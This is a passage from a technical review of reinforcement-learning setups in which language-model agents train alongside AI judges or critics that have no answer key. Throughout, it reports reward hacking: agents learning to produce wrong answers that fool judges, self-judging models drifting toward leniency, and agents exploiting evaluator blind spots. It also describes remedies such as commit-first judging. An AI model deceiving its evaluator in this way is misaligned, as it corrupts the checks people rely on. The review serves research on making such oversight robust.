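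Almost all the evidence on training comes from problems with a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues plan to try tasks without one, perhaps measuring the results with a stronger judge that isn't used in training. In an early test on less checkable work, *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) asked AI judges to identify AI safety research that someone had subtly sabotaged. Debate gave little or no advantage over a judge working alone. Using many agents that each looked for one specific kind of sabotage worked better, but the improvement was small enough to be noise.

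## Co-training a judge when there is no answer key

Several research groups have let the judge change along with the agent on tasks with no answer key, whereas debate training keeps the judge fixed. One model, or several copies of it, sets the tasks, answers them and judges the answers. This takes very little human work, and the tasks can get harder as the agent improves.

A verifier trained on known answers earns reward for being right. Without an answer key, the judge needs another training signal. Four recent systems each use a different one, and the choice largely determines whether the judge can become more accurate or only more confident.

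### A judge rewarded for its format

In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three roles. A *task-setter* writes a question, the agent answers it, and the judge scores both the question and the answer. The judge follows a strict written rubric that limits any answer with a factual or arithmetical error to 3 out of 10. The three roles share one set of weights, so every update changes all of them.

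With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rewards are

task-setter: (Q + (1 − S) + F)/3

agent: (S + F)/2

judge: F

where Q is the judge's score for the question, S is its score for the answer (for the task-setter, the average over five answers), and F is a score for correct formatting. The task-setter therefore gains when the agent fails. A clear question with Q = 0.9 earns 0.87 if the agent's answers average 0.3, but only 0.67 if they average 0.9.

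This also rewards bad questions. A self-contradictory question with Q = 0.2 and S = 0.1 earns 0.70, more than the clear but easy one. The researchers keep such questions out of training by discarding any with Q below 0.7. Removing this filter did more damage than any other change they tested. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) similarly found that the rate at which bad data gets through the filter determines whether this kind of training collapses.

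The judge earns its own reward for putting the score in the right place, whether or not the score is accurate. A judge that gives every wrong answer 10 out of 10 still earns full reward. The judge's accuracy can change only as a side effect of training the shared weights.

Even so, the model's average over 22 benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 58.5 when the process started from 16 questions that the model had written itself. It reached 59.9 when the task-setter could also draw on 967 questions from existing datasets, without their answers. Some of the gain may come from better presentation, because formatting makes up half of the agent's reward. One of the largest gains was on a reading-comprehension test, from 78.2 to 92.3.

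It's unclear how much the judge's training contributed. Without it, the average fell by 2.6 points to 57.2. But removing the format reward lowered the average by only 0.4 points, even though that reward is the judge's only training signal. If that run removed the reward for all three roles, neither run trained the judge, and the results should have been closer. Differences of about two points may just be variation between runs.

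A model that shares weights with its judge can also easily raise its reward by grading more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a model that checks its own answers against a list of requirements and drifts towards marking every requirement as met. A simple version of this training lowered the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, by about 19 points over 400 steps.

### Labels from how the answers came about

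*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a more informative signal. Its judge is a separate reward model trained on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. The labels don't depend on the judge's own assessments.

There are two kinds of pair. In a *role pair*, the agent and the task-setter both answer the same task, and the agent's answer is labelled better because only the agent has trained to answer well. In an *amplification pair*, the task-setter splits a task into three to five parts, the agent solves each part, and the task-setter combines the results. The combined answer is labelled better than the agent's single attempt at the whole task. Amplification pairs are meant to expose the judge to work slightly better than the agent can yet produce unaided.

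The judge learns from these pairs the way an ordinary reward model learns from human comparisons. In each round the task-setter receives 5 updates, the agent 15 and the judge 8. The agent's reward is the judge's score, and the task-setter's is 1 minus the agent's average score, with penalties for repetitive or badly formatted tasks. The agent trains on the tasks where its answers' scores vary most.

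To estimate how often the labels were right, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. Its verdicts matched the labels for 88 per cent of the role pairs in round one, falling to about 66 per cent later as the tasks became harder for both models. For the amplification pairs, they matched only 21 per cent in round one, but passed 50 per cent in round four and later reached 70 to 80 per cent. The judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds, so if Claude's verdicts were correct, only about 55 per cent of the labels were right at the start.

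The judge's accuracy still rose from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models. Most of the gain came on pairs where the better answer is the plainer one, which suggests that the judge came to rely less on polish.

The table shows average benchmark scores for the agent, which started from Qwen3-4B-Base. There are two rival methods. R-Zero rewards answers that match the agent's most common answer. G-Zero has no judge and trains the agent on pairs of its own answers built from hints.

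| Method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, frozen 8B judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero, adapting 8B judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| J-Zero, frozen 3B judge | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| J-Zero, adapting 3B judge | 52.6 | 22.3 |

R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in round two, while J-Zero was still improving when the experiment ended in round ten. The version with a frozen judge kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off. This is reasonable evidence that adapting the judge prolongs improvement, although ten rounds were only 150 updates of the agent.

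Adaptation explains only part of J-Zero's lead. With the frozen 8B judge, the agent made about 80 per cent of the full gain on checkable tasks and 60 per cent on open-ended ones. The judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model already trained on a large collection of preferences. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers to the loop, not to the judge's earlier training. On open-ended tasks, switching from the frozen 8B judge to the frozen 3B one added 3.2 points, not much less than the 4.4 points from letting the 8B judge adapt.

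The gain also depends on the starting model. Qwen3-4B-Base hadn't been trained to act as an assistant, so part of its gain may have come from learning to answer requests at all. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already had that training, raised its overall average by only 1.1 points.

### Rewarding a judge for agreeing with itself

In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B compare its own answers in pairs. For each prompt, the model writes four answers and judges each of the six pairs four times, half the time with the answers in reverse order. An answer's reward is based on the share of comparisons it wins. The judge earns 1 for a verdict that agrees with the overall ranking, −1 for one that disagrees, and 0 for a tie.

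Comparisons prevent the drift towards leniency, because every comparison has a loser. But the judge is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority, so training removes its random errors and strengthens its consistent ones. Suppose it compares two answers four times, choosing the one with a grand closing sentence three times and the plainer one once because it is more accurate. If the overall ranking follows the majority, the three poor verdicts each receive a reward of 1 and the good one receives −1.

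The researchers were able to correct two consistent errors because they knew what to look for. When pairs were not also shown in reversed order, the judge came to prefer whichever answer came second. The average summary also grew from roughly 600 tokens to over 1,000 when length was not controlled. The researchers controlled length by counting only pairs whose lengths differed by less than about 20 per cent and giving shorter winners more credit.

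After a few dozen updates, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 52.4 to 59.9 per cent. Without the judge's consistency reward, it reached 54.5 per cent. The reward therefore seemed to help, probably because many of the judge's original errors were random.

### An evaluator with rising demands

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, apply a similar idea to long research reports. Their system, SCORE, uses one model as both agent and evaluator. For each question, the evaluator chooses and weights criteria, such as completeness or quality of citations, and then searches for evidence and scores eight reports. A report's reward is

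a × (1 + Σ wⱼsⱼ),

where a is a score for validity or accuracy, sⱼ is the score on criterion j and wⱼ is its weight. Because a multiplies everything else, an invalid report can't make up for it with good style.

In one example, a report on when Texas law allows deadly force to protect property left out several conditions, including that some of the offences must happen at night. The report scored 7 for factuality under a fixed set of general criteria, but 3 under criteria the evaluator chose to suit a legal question.

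The evaluator's reward depends on how similar the eight reports' conclusions are, measured by the distinctive words they share. If all eight reach the same false conclusion in similar words, the evaluator gets a very high reward. It has no direct incentive to raise the standard. A stronger, fixed model, GPT-5.2, raises it by reading the training statistics every five updates and changing the evaluator's rules, for example to require a particular criterion or more searches.

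When the researchers froze the agent and trained only the evaluator, the share of valid citations fell sharply. They concluded that the evaluator had learned to choose superficial criteria that made reports more alike, and to avoid asking for citations, which make reports differ.

Training both the agent and the judge with the SCORE research framework raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall score from 32.0 to 35.9, but ordinary DPO reached almost the same score. SCORE had a clearer advantage in citations. It raised the share that were valid from 36 to 66 per cent, while DPO lowered it to 31 per cent.

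More training data made the system collapse sooner. Zhu and colleagues report that the agent gradually found the evaluator's blind spots, factual accuracy declined, and the reward rose, then fell. They used only 255 questions for Qwen and recommend strict early stopping.

### Who did the final scoring

A co-trained judge can't show that its own agent has improved, so the final scorer matters a great deal.

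| System | Final scorer | Could it share the judge's errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Agent Evolve | Program tests for code; Nemotron-70B comparing other answers with the correct ones | Unlikely, except when matching answers |
| J-Zero, checkable tasks | Answer keys and programs, with Qwen3.6-27B helping to match maths answers | Unlikely |
| J-Zero, open-ended tasks | Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B | Yes |
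| SERL | GPT-4o, and AlpacaEval 2.0 | Yes |
| SCORE | GPT-5.2 | Yes, and it also set the evaluator's rules |

The results on checkable tasks are the strongest. J-Zero's agent raised its score on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 6.7 to 15.8 per cent, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. Persuasive writing can't produce a gain like that. But the researchers used the same benchmarks to select and evaluate each model. They stopped training when a method's benchmark scores began to fall and reported the checkpoint before the decline.

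J-Zero's largest gain on open-ended tasks was on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a Qwen agent's score rose from 6.2 to 28.6 per cent, but the grader was also a Qwen model. Gemma, a grader from a different family, also rated the agent's creative writing as clearly improved, so family preference doesn't explain the whole gain.

Ou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave very similar verdicts on summaries. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular grader, but two models from the same company may well have the same preferences. The trained model's summaries were also 12 per cent longer than the original model's, and its stories were 21 per cent longer.

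In SCORE, GPT-5.2 influenced the criteria during training and applied its own criteria afterwards. The agent may have learned what GPT-5.2 rates highly in a report, which could overlap a good deal with what a human reader needs but isn't the same.

### Self-play that made errors more convincing

Zhou tested how far a judge's approval can diverge from the truth in this kind of loop. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B answered 128 school maths questions four times each and judged its own answers. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by requiring a format that left it almost no room to reason.

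On 1,319 test questions, the judge accepted 72 per cent of answers before training and 94 per cent afterwards, while the share of correct answers went from 21 to 20 per cent. Its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65 to 91 per cent. Three runs gave nearly the same result.

The model was both agent and judge, so it might have become a more lenient judge. To test this, Zhou had the original judge score the new answers. That judge's false-positive rate still rose from 65 to 89 per cent on a sample of 128 questions, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. They had also become shorter on average, which rules out padding as the explanation. When an answer key supplied the reward instead, the judge's approval stayed in line with accuracy.

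Judges not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The panel in the last row accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the agent's own model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Strict panel of three | 44% | 55% |

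These figures come from the run that affected the panel least. Across three runs, the panel ended up accepting an average of 65 per cent of wrong answers.

If the three judges made independent mistakes, the panel's rate of accepting wrong answers would be the product of their rates in the table. Before training, that product was about 24 per cent, but the panel accepted 44 per cent. The judges therefore shared many errors from the start, and self-play produced more answers that fooled all three. Of the 255 wrong answers that the panel newly accepted, 117 had previously fooled none of the judges.

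Using the panel as the reward raised its false-positive rate from 41 to 73 per cent, and raised that of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that had no part in the reward from 56 to 85 per cent. Zhou argues that no ordinary voting rule can prevent this if every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, because a more plausible wrong answer is then more likely to win each judge's vote.

The effect is strong but does not always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both agent and judge, approval became inflated in three of five runs and stayed about level in the other two.

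### Answering before judging

The judge's original prompt already included an instruction to solve each problem independently. Zhou tried a firmer instruction to recompute the answer and reject it when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers. Zhou fixed this by making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the agent's, and accept only a match. The judge then accepted only 1.2 per cent of wrong answers, even though it could see the agent's answer throughout. Hiding that answer until the judge had finished worked about equally well, and the judge still accepted 97 per cent of correct answers.

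An answer printed in *Multi-Agent Evolve* shows why it helps for the judge to try the problem first. The question is how many colours a map of five regions needs if neighbours must differ. The agent cites the four-colour theorem and gives a valid colouring that uses four. A judge that only checks the colouring will find nothing wrong, but one that has already tried the problem is likely to discover that three colours are enough.

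As explained earlier, the judge–truth gap can't exceed the agent's error rate. Self-play brought the Qwen3-4B agent's gap to 74 points out of a possible 79. When the same model could reason before answering, it started at 84 per cent accuracy on a related set of problems, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and it was only 9.

The other limit applies to a judge that answers first. It can accept a wrong answer only if it independently reaches that same wrong answer, so

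false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s,

where s is the judge's accuracy on the problems the agent got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93 per cent, so the limit is 7 per cent. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to a maths problem usually differ. The limit also works as a test of independence. A judge that says it has solved the problem for itself but accepts 71.9 per cent of wrong answers must be letting the agent's answer influence its own.

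The repair therefore depends on whether the judge can solve the task. In a further test, Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each problem and selected one that the judge approved. When the judge had to write its own solution first, the judge–truth gap fell from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but grew from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

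*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found the same limitation in a system that evolves a population of candidate programs. On one task, the judge's own solution was correct, and the gap between its scores and the hidden tests disappeared. On another, the judge's solution accepted badly formed input and scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, and in one run the whole population settled at exactly that score.

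The school maths experiment was unusually favourable to the repair because the judge was, in effect, a fairly good answer key. The agent had almost no room to reason and got about 20 per cent right, while the same model got 93 per cent right as a judge that solved the problems first. When an agent is at the limit of its ability and a copy of the same model judges it with the same freedom to reason, the judge also gets most of the agent's failed problems wrong. If s on those problems is 20 per cent, the limit on false positives is 80 per cent, which offers little protection.

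Zhou also used the repaired judge as the training reward. The repair stopped the agent from learning to deceive the judge, which accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but the agent's maths accuracy stayed roughly flat. The repair works only when answers can be matched exactly. For open-ended work such as a biography, the judge might first write down the main events it expects to find, but Zhou leaves this to future research.

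### Whether the results conflict

In one set of experiments, agents improved under judges with no answer key, while in another, an agent learned only to persuade. Differences in the experimental conditions probably explain most of the difference in results.

Zhou's agent had very little room to become more accurate. Its accuracy rose by only 3 points even when an answer key supplied the reward. Two rounds of training could change almost nothing except how convincing its wrong answers looked. The agents in *Multi-Agent Evolve* and *J-Zero* could reason before answering, and a reward for better-looking work would often have favoured work that was actually better.

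The experiments also measured different things. The main results for the four co-trained systems are benchmark scores and win rates, which don't show whether the judge accepted more wrong answers as training went on. An agent can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time. J-Zero's judge improved on RM-Bench, but in the *Cooper* experiments, two judges with almost the same accuracy on a fixed test differed greatly in how easily an agent exploited them. SCORE, which trained on more data in some runs, did show the failure that Zhou describes.

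Zhou's loop didn't train the model to judge better, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a judge that adapts as J-Zero's does. J-Zero's labels give some reason for optimism, because they don't depend on the judge's opinion and can correct it. But they can correct only errors that differ between the two answers in a pair. If the agent wrongly believes that a university exists, the claim will probably appear in both its one-go answer and its combined answer, and the judge will learn nothing about it.

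Results from majority voting, which uses the agent's most common answer as the answer key, support the view that the outcome depends on the conditions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable checkers, describes one case in which the most common answer was right only 37 per cent of the time at the start, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. This can happen when wrong answers are scattered. If 5 of 64 answers agree on a wrong number and the other 59 are wrong in different ways, the answer key is wrong, but the 59 still correctly receive no reward.

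The method raised one model's score on a competition exam from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. In another case, accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent while the reward rose. As an agent becomes more consistent, more of its wrong answers agree with each other, so when the majority answer is wrong, most of the wrong answers can be rewarded.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) focuses on whether the errors in a reward have a shared component across a batch of answers. Unrelated errors tend to cancel out over many updates, while shared ones push the agent in the same direction every time. According to the paper, the conditions under which training without labels works are still unsettled.

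A small number of well-chosen outside labels can help a great deal. In one study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, outside labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random. Techniques that stabilise training without outside information only delayed the collapse and couldn't correct a consensus that was consistently wrong.

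Developers can also estimate the risk before training starts. Zhou multiplies the judge's initial false-positive rate by the agent's initial error rate. For the Qwen3-4B agent, this gives 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51. If the judge accepted 10 per cent of wrong answers and the agent was right 80 per cent of the time, the score would be 0.02. Ranking Zhou's settings by this score matched their ranking by how much training inflated the judge's approval, but the score doesn't predict how large the inflation will be. Calculating it requires some answers whose correctness the developer already knows, so even a loop designed to run without labels needs a few labels before it begins.

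## Keeping the agent and the critic in balance

When a critic or judge learns alongside the agent, each model trains against an opponent that keeps changing. The two may improve together, but they may also cycle without making progress, or one may get so far ahead that the other stops learning. These failures can happen even when the reward contains no mistake.

### Why two learners can fail to settle

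In the simplest example, one player chooses a number x to make the product xy as small as possible, while the other chooses y to make it as large as possible. The solution is x = 0 and y = 0, because neither player can then gain by moving alone. Each player follows the slope of xy, so with a step size of η the updates are

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx.

Suppose both players move at once, with steps of 0.1, starting from (1, 0). They go to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299), circling the solution. Squaring the two updates and adding them gives

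new x² + new y² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

so the squared distance from the solution grows by 1 per cent a step. After 100 steps it is 2.70 and the distance is about 1.64. The players have gone round just over one and a half times and are further away than when they started. Smaller steps only slow this down. With steps of 0.01, it takes 1,000 of them to go equally far round, and the distance is then 1.05.

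Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, used this game to explain why generative adversarial networks (GANs) are hard to train, and compared several ways of playing it. If the players take turns, so that the second responds to the new x, the distance neither grows nor shrinks for long, staying between 0.98 and 1.03 in the example. If each player calculates the slope one step ahead and applies it from the current position, the distance falls to 0.61 after 100 steps.

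Averaging all the positions also works when the players take turns, because the average of the points on a circle is its centre. But *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) points out that averaging a GAN's weights this way produces a nonsensical model.

The circling also occurs with more than two numbers. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that in the many-variable version of the game, simultaneous steps of any size diverge, while alternating steps stay bounded if they are small enough.

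The xy game has no noise, so it shows that two learners can fail to settle solely because of how they respond to each other. This doesn't imply that two language models will do the same. The game has no term that pulls either player back, as a KL penalty does. Adding a penalty of ½μx² to the first player's objective makes even the simultaneous version converge if μ is larger than the step size. Language models also learn from noisy samples, and developers usually stop training long before any equilibrium. In addition, a co-trained verifier isn't a direct opponent of the agent.

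Training that settles hasn't necessarily succeeded either. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) analyses a version of the game slightly closer to neural networks, in which each player's parameters first pass through a curved function. The players can still cycle, and they can also settle at points that don't solve the game.

### Failures and their signs

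As the debates without word limits showed, a critic that is too strong can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's influence on training is

(reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

If four answers earn 0, 0, 0 and 1, the last gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the critic defeats all four, every difference from the average is zero, even if one answer was much better than the rest. The same happens if the critic is too weak and all four answers earn 1. Developers can therefore track the share of groups with identical rewards and use the average reward to see whether the critic is too strong or too weak.

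Weak critics can also give poor advice. *Prompt Codebooks* (2026) describes a method that learns instructions for a language model. Replacing the method's 8-billion-parameter critic with a 3-billion-parameter one lowered the average score by 9.5 points, while freezing the larger critic lowered it by only 4.4.

Cycling is easiest to see when one model's reward swings. Cai and colleagues used a discriminator that compares the agent's answer with an expert's. When they trained it only on the agent's latest work, the discriminator's reward began to swing sharply after about 300 steps. The agent was apparently rotating through a fixed set of tricks, reusing each one once the discriminator no longer caught it. Eventually the discriminator called every comparison a tie, and progress stopped.

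The agent's range of outputs can also narrow. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models by having them play noughts and crosses, simplified poker and a negotiation game against themselves. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 100 updates, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

The researchers prevented this by keeping a separate running average of the reward, or baseline, for each role in each game and subtracting it before every update. If the first player wins 70 per cent of games, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its average reward is 0.4. Without the correction, training reinforces whatever the model writes when it moves first. A critic that wins most of its debates would have the same unearned advantage if it shared a baseline with the agent.

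*SPIRAL* also shows that a model can improve substantially while its win rate stays steady. The model won 52.3 per cent of games against a slightly older copy of itself at step 16 and 50.9 per cent at step 384. Meanwhile, training on all three games raised the average reasoning score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0 to 44.5.

### Playing old versions against new ones

The cross-play that Kenton and colleagues used can distinguish progress from cycling if it includes copies from far apart in the run. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of contests the agent wins.

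| Agent | Progress: early critic | Progress: middle critic | Progress: late critic | Cycling: early critic | Cycling: middle critic | Cycling: late critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 35 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Middle | 65 | 50 | 35 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Late | 80 | 65 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 |

In both cases, the agent wins half its contests against the critic of its own time. Each new agent also beats the critic from just before it, so comparing only neighbouring versions would suggest progress in both. Testing the late agent against the early critic reveals the cycling, because an agent that has really improved wins 80 per cent of these contests and one that has merely changed tactics wins 20 per cent. If neither model had changed, every figure would be 50 per cent.

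Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues tried such tournaments with GANs in *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018) and found them a useful measure of progress. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), the team used 20 saved copies from one training run on images of house numbers, and the ratings tracked progress about as well as a separate image classifier did.

But a tournament between related agents can mislead. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several training recipes for a card game. Agents from one recipe did best against all the outside opponents, including two language models, which scored 7.3 per cent against them. Yet the same agents had an average rank of 17.7 in a playoff among the 20 trained agents. Another recipe's agents had an average rank of 5.4 in the playoff, but the language models scored 11.6 per cent against them. The risk is greater with a critic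 and a persuadable judge, because an agent can beat every old critic just by becoming more persuasive, so the hidden check is still necessary.

### Controlling pace and strength

The theory favours alternating updates, and many of the systems described above use them. TraceForge is one, and it also stopped its discriminator's early training while the agent still had a chance of fooling it. But Cai and colleagues put both models' examples in one batch and update the models together, and their training on maths stayed stable. They didn't test both methods on the same system, so the case for alternation is still mainly theoretical.

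Mixing the batches also let them choose how much each role counts in the update. They gave the discriminator eight ninths of the weight on the DeepMath problems and split it equally on the easier Countdown puzzles. On poetry, the balance mattered but didn't have to be exact. Giving the agent 80, 67 and 33 per cent of the weight led to validation scores of 64.0, 68.8 and 66.2, respectively.

There is less evidence about learning rates. Kenton and colleagues lowered their learning rate to stabilise debate training, but that doesn't test the effect of giving the two models different rates. The critic-training system ECHO, described below, used the same rate for both.

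The evidence points more to a minimum level of ability for the critic than to a best ratio of critic size to agent size. TraceForge's small discriminator failed, as did the small critic in *Prompt Codebooks*. Past that minimum, a bigger critic may not help. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, replaced smaller critics with larger ones while keeping the agent and its first drafts the same. An AI judge rated the larger critics' comments more highly, but on average the agent followed them no better and its revisions hardly improved.

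### Keeping past opponents in play

The remedy for forgetting in the critic is to keep training it on the agent's old answers. Cai and colleagues drew half of the discriminator's examples from everything the agent had written so far and half from its latest answers. With this store of past answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent scored 41.3 per cent on DeepMath, compared with 35.4 per cent without it, each with a standard error of about 2 points. Removing the store lowered the score more than removing any other single part of their method, and the swings in the discriminator's reward support their explanation.

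A related approach is to train the agent against old versions of its opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that choosing among them with equal probability prevents cycles but wastes many contests on opponents too weak for the agent to learn from. Prioritised selection avoids this waste by choosing each opponent with a probability that depends on x, the agent's win rate against it. Suppose the agent wins 90, 50 and 10 per cent of its contests against three old critics.

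| Weight for each opponent | Agent wins 90% | Agent wins 50% | Agent wins 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| x(1 − x) | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Under the second rule, the agent trains mostly against the hardest opponent, and under the third, mostly against the most evenly matched one. The third is probably safer for an agent whose critic wins nearly every time, because the hardest opponent may defeat every answer in a group.

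Training against old opponents doesn't always help. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), another card game study, agents that played only their current selves did better than agents that played saved copies, by 1.4 to 6.1 points across two learning algorithms and three measures. The researchers suggest that a mixture of old copies puts less pressure on the agent to adapt. If a run shows no sign of cycling, old opponents may be unnecessary.

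Opponents from outside the training run are useful when mixed with others but risky alone. In *MARSHAL* (2025), language models that trained only against fixed expert players overfitted to them. *SPIRAL*'s models also stopped improving at reasoning once they had learned to beat a fixed opponent. But the successful recipe in *Alpha-Kitten* reserved a minimum share of games for fixed opponents, and the same recipe without that minimum did worst of all against the language models.

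### Separate or shared weights

A single model that acts as both agent and critic needs less memory than two separate models, and what it learns in one role may help in the other. When Cai and colleagues used two models, accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3 to 39.4 per cent, though a difference that small could be due to chance. Adding a discriminator with shared weights made each training step 15 to 32 per cent longer than in ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer checker.

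A critic that shares the agent's weights also shares its blind spots, and a critic from another model family might have different ones. *Prompt Codebooks* tested such a critic, using models of equal size. An adapting critic from the agent's own family scored about 49.4, an adapting critic from another family scored 46.6, and a frozen critic from the agent's family scored 45.0. Changing families therefore removed more than half of the gain from adaptation. These benchmark scores don't show which critic would have been harder to exploit over a long run.

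### Starting with an easier standard

If a strict judge rejects everything at first, the developer can begin with a simpler one. *FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that sharpen low-resolution photographs. The simple judge gives each image a single quality score. The strict judge also maps local defects, such as a patch of unnatural texture, and uses that map in its score.

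They made the strict judge's training data by pasting flawed regions from sharpened images into clean photographs, 30,000 times. They then added the defect map in stages, enlarging that part of the judge each time, and trained the agent against the judge at each stage. To keep scores comparable between stages, they penalised the judge if its score for a clean photograph differed from the original judge's.

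The table shows the results for one agent on MUSIQ, an automatic measure of image quality that wasn't used as the reward.

| Judge during training | MUSIQ |
|---|---|
| No training against a judge | 71.8 |
| Simple throughout | 70.5 |
| Strict from the start | 72.0 |
| Increasingly strict | 73.5 |

Training against the simple judge raised that judge's score but lowered MUSIQ, a clear case of reward hacking. The strict judge avoided this, but its rewards fluctuated so much early on that the agent barely improved. Almost all the benefit of the better judge came from introducing it gradually. Keeping the judge the same size and slowly giving more weight to local defects in its training worked less well, scoring 72.8.

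The judge learned from prepared images rather than the agent's latest mistakes, so this is a planned curriculum more than a contest. The idea could carry over to text. For example, a judge of biographies could start by checking dates and assess balance later. But the easy stage should probably be short, because Wolf and colleagues found that agents were hard to correct once they had learned to exploit an early judge.

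### ECHO and the cost of an outdated critic

Even a good critic can go out of date as the agent's mistakes change. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ECHO, a system designed to prevent this. The agent attempts a task, and an outside scorer scores the attempt between 0 and 1. The critic sees the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques. The agent then tries again with each critique, and both models update on the results.

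The critic earns reward when the second attempt is better:

reward = log((1.1 − old score) / (1.1 − new score)).

Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. The formula therefore encourages the critic to look for small remaining faults in good work. It also gives the critic and the agent the same goal, so ECHO tests whether critics become outdated, but not whether two opponents can stay in balance.

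The researchers compared ECHO with a version whose critic never trained, and with ordinary GRPO without a critic. The tasks were shopping on a simulated website, doing household jobs in a text-based world, running simulated science experiments and answering questions by searching.

| Agent | Training | Shopping | Household | Science | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
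| Qwen3-4B | Frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Adapting critic | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No critic | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Frozen critic | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adapting critic | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 |

Freezing the critic lowered the smaller agent's score by 8.3 points on average and the larger agent's by 6.0. (The paper lists 9.25 for the smaller agent, which doesn't match the individual scores it reports.) On the science tasks, the agent did much worse with a frozen critic than with no critic, perhaps because it followed advice that no longer applied.

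However, the frozen critic kept its original weights, so it had never been trained to give useful advice on these tasks. Some of the drop in performance must come from this lack of training rather than from the critic going out of date. Freezing a critic halfway through training would have separated the two effects. In the shopping runs, the agent with the frozen critic did well early on and fell behind later, which is some evidence that the critic did go out of date.

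As the theory predicts, the adapting critic's comments also became more specific. On the shopping tasks, the share that gave only general guidance fell from 62 to 9 per cent, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13 to 42 per cent. Late in training, second attempts scored 7.5 points higher than first attempts when the agent received a critique, but only 0.2 points higher when it did not. ECHO took 11 to 25 per cent longer to train than GRPO.

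Li and colleagues acknowledge that the same outside scorer supplies the rewards for both the agent and the critic. If the scorer has a weakness, the critic may learn to point the agent towards it.

### Rewarding critiques the agent can use

Open-ended writing has no such scorer, and a better second draft doesn't prove that the critique was useful, because the agent might have ignored it and improved anyway. In an August 2026 study, Kim and colleagues therefore have a fixed AI judge, gpt-oss-120B, read the task, first draft, critique and revision together. The judge assesses whether the critique is valid, whether the agent adopted it, whether the targeted weakness improved and whether the revision still follows the task. Its score from 1 to 10, called TAISCORE, is the critic's reward.

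DPO trains the agent to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. In the adapting version, the researchers update the critic and then the agent in each of three rounds. In the fixed version, they train the critic once, freeze it, and then train the agent in one stage, using the same total number of examples. The agent and the trained critics started from Qwen3-8B. WritingBench scores writing quality, and key-point recall is the percentage of expected points that a research report covers.

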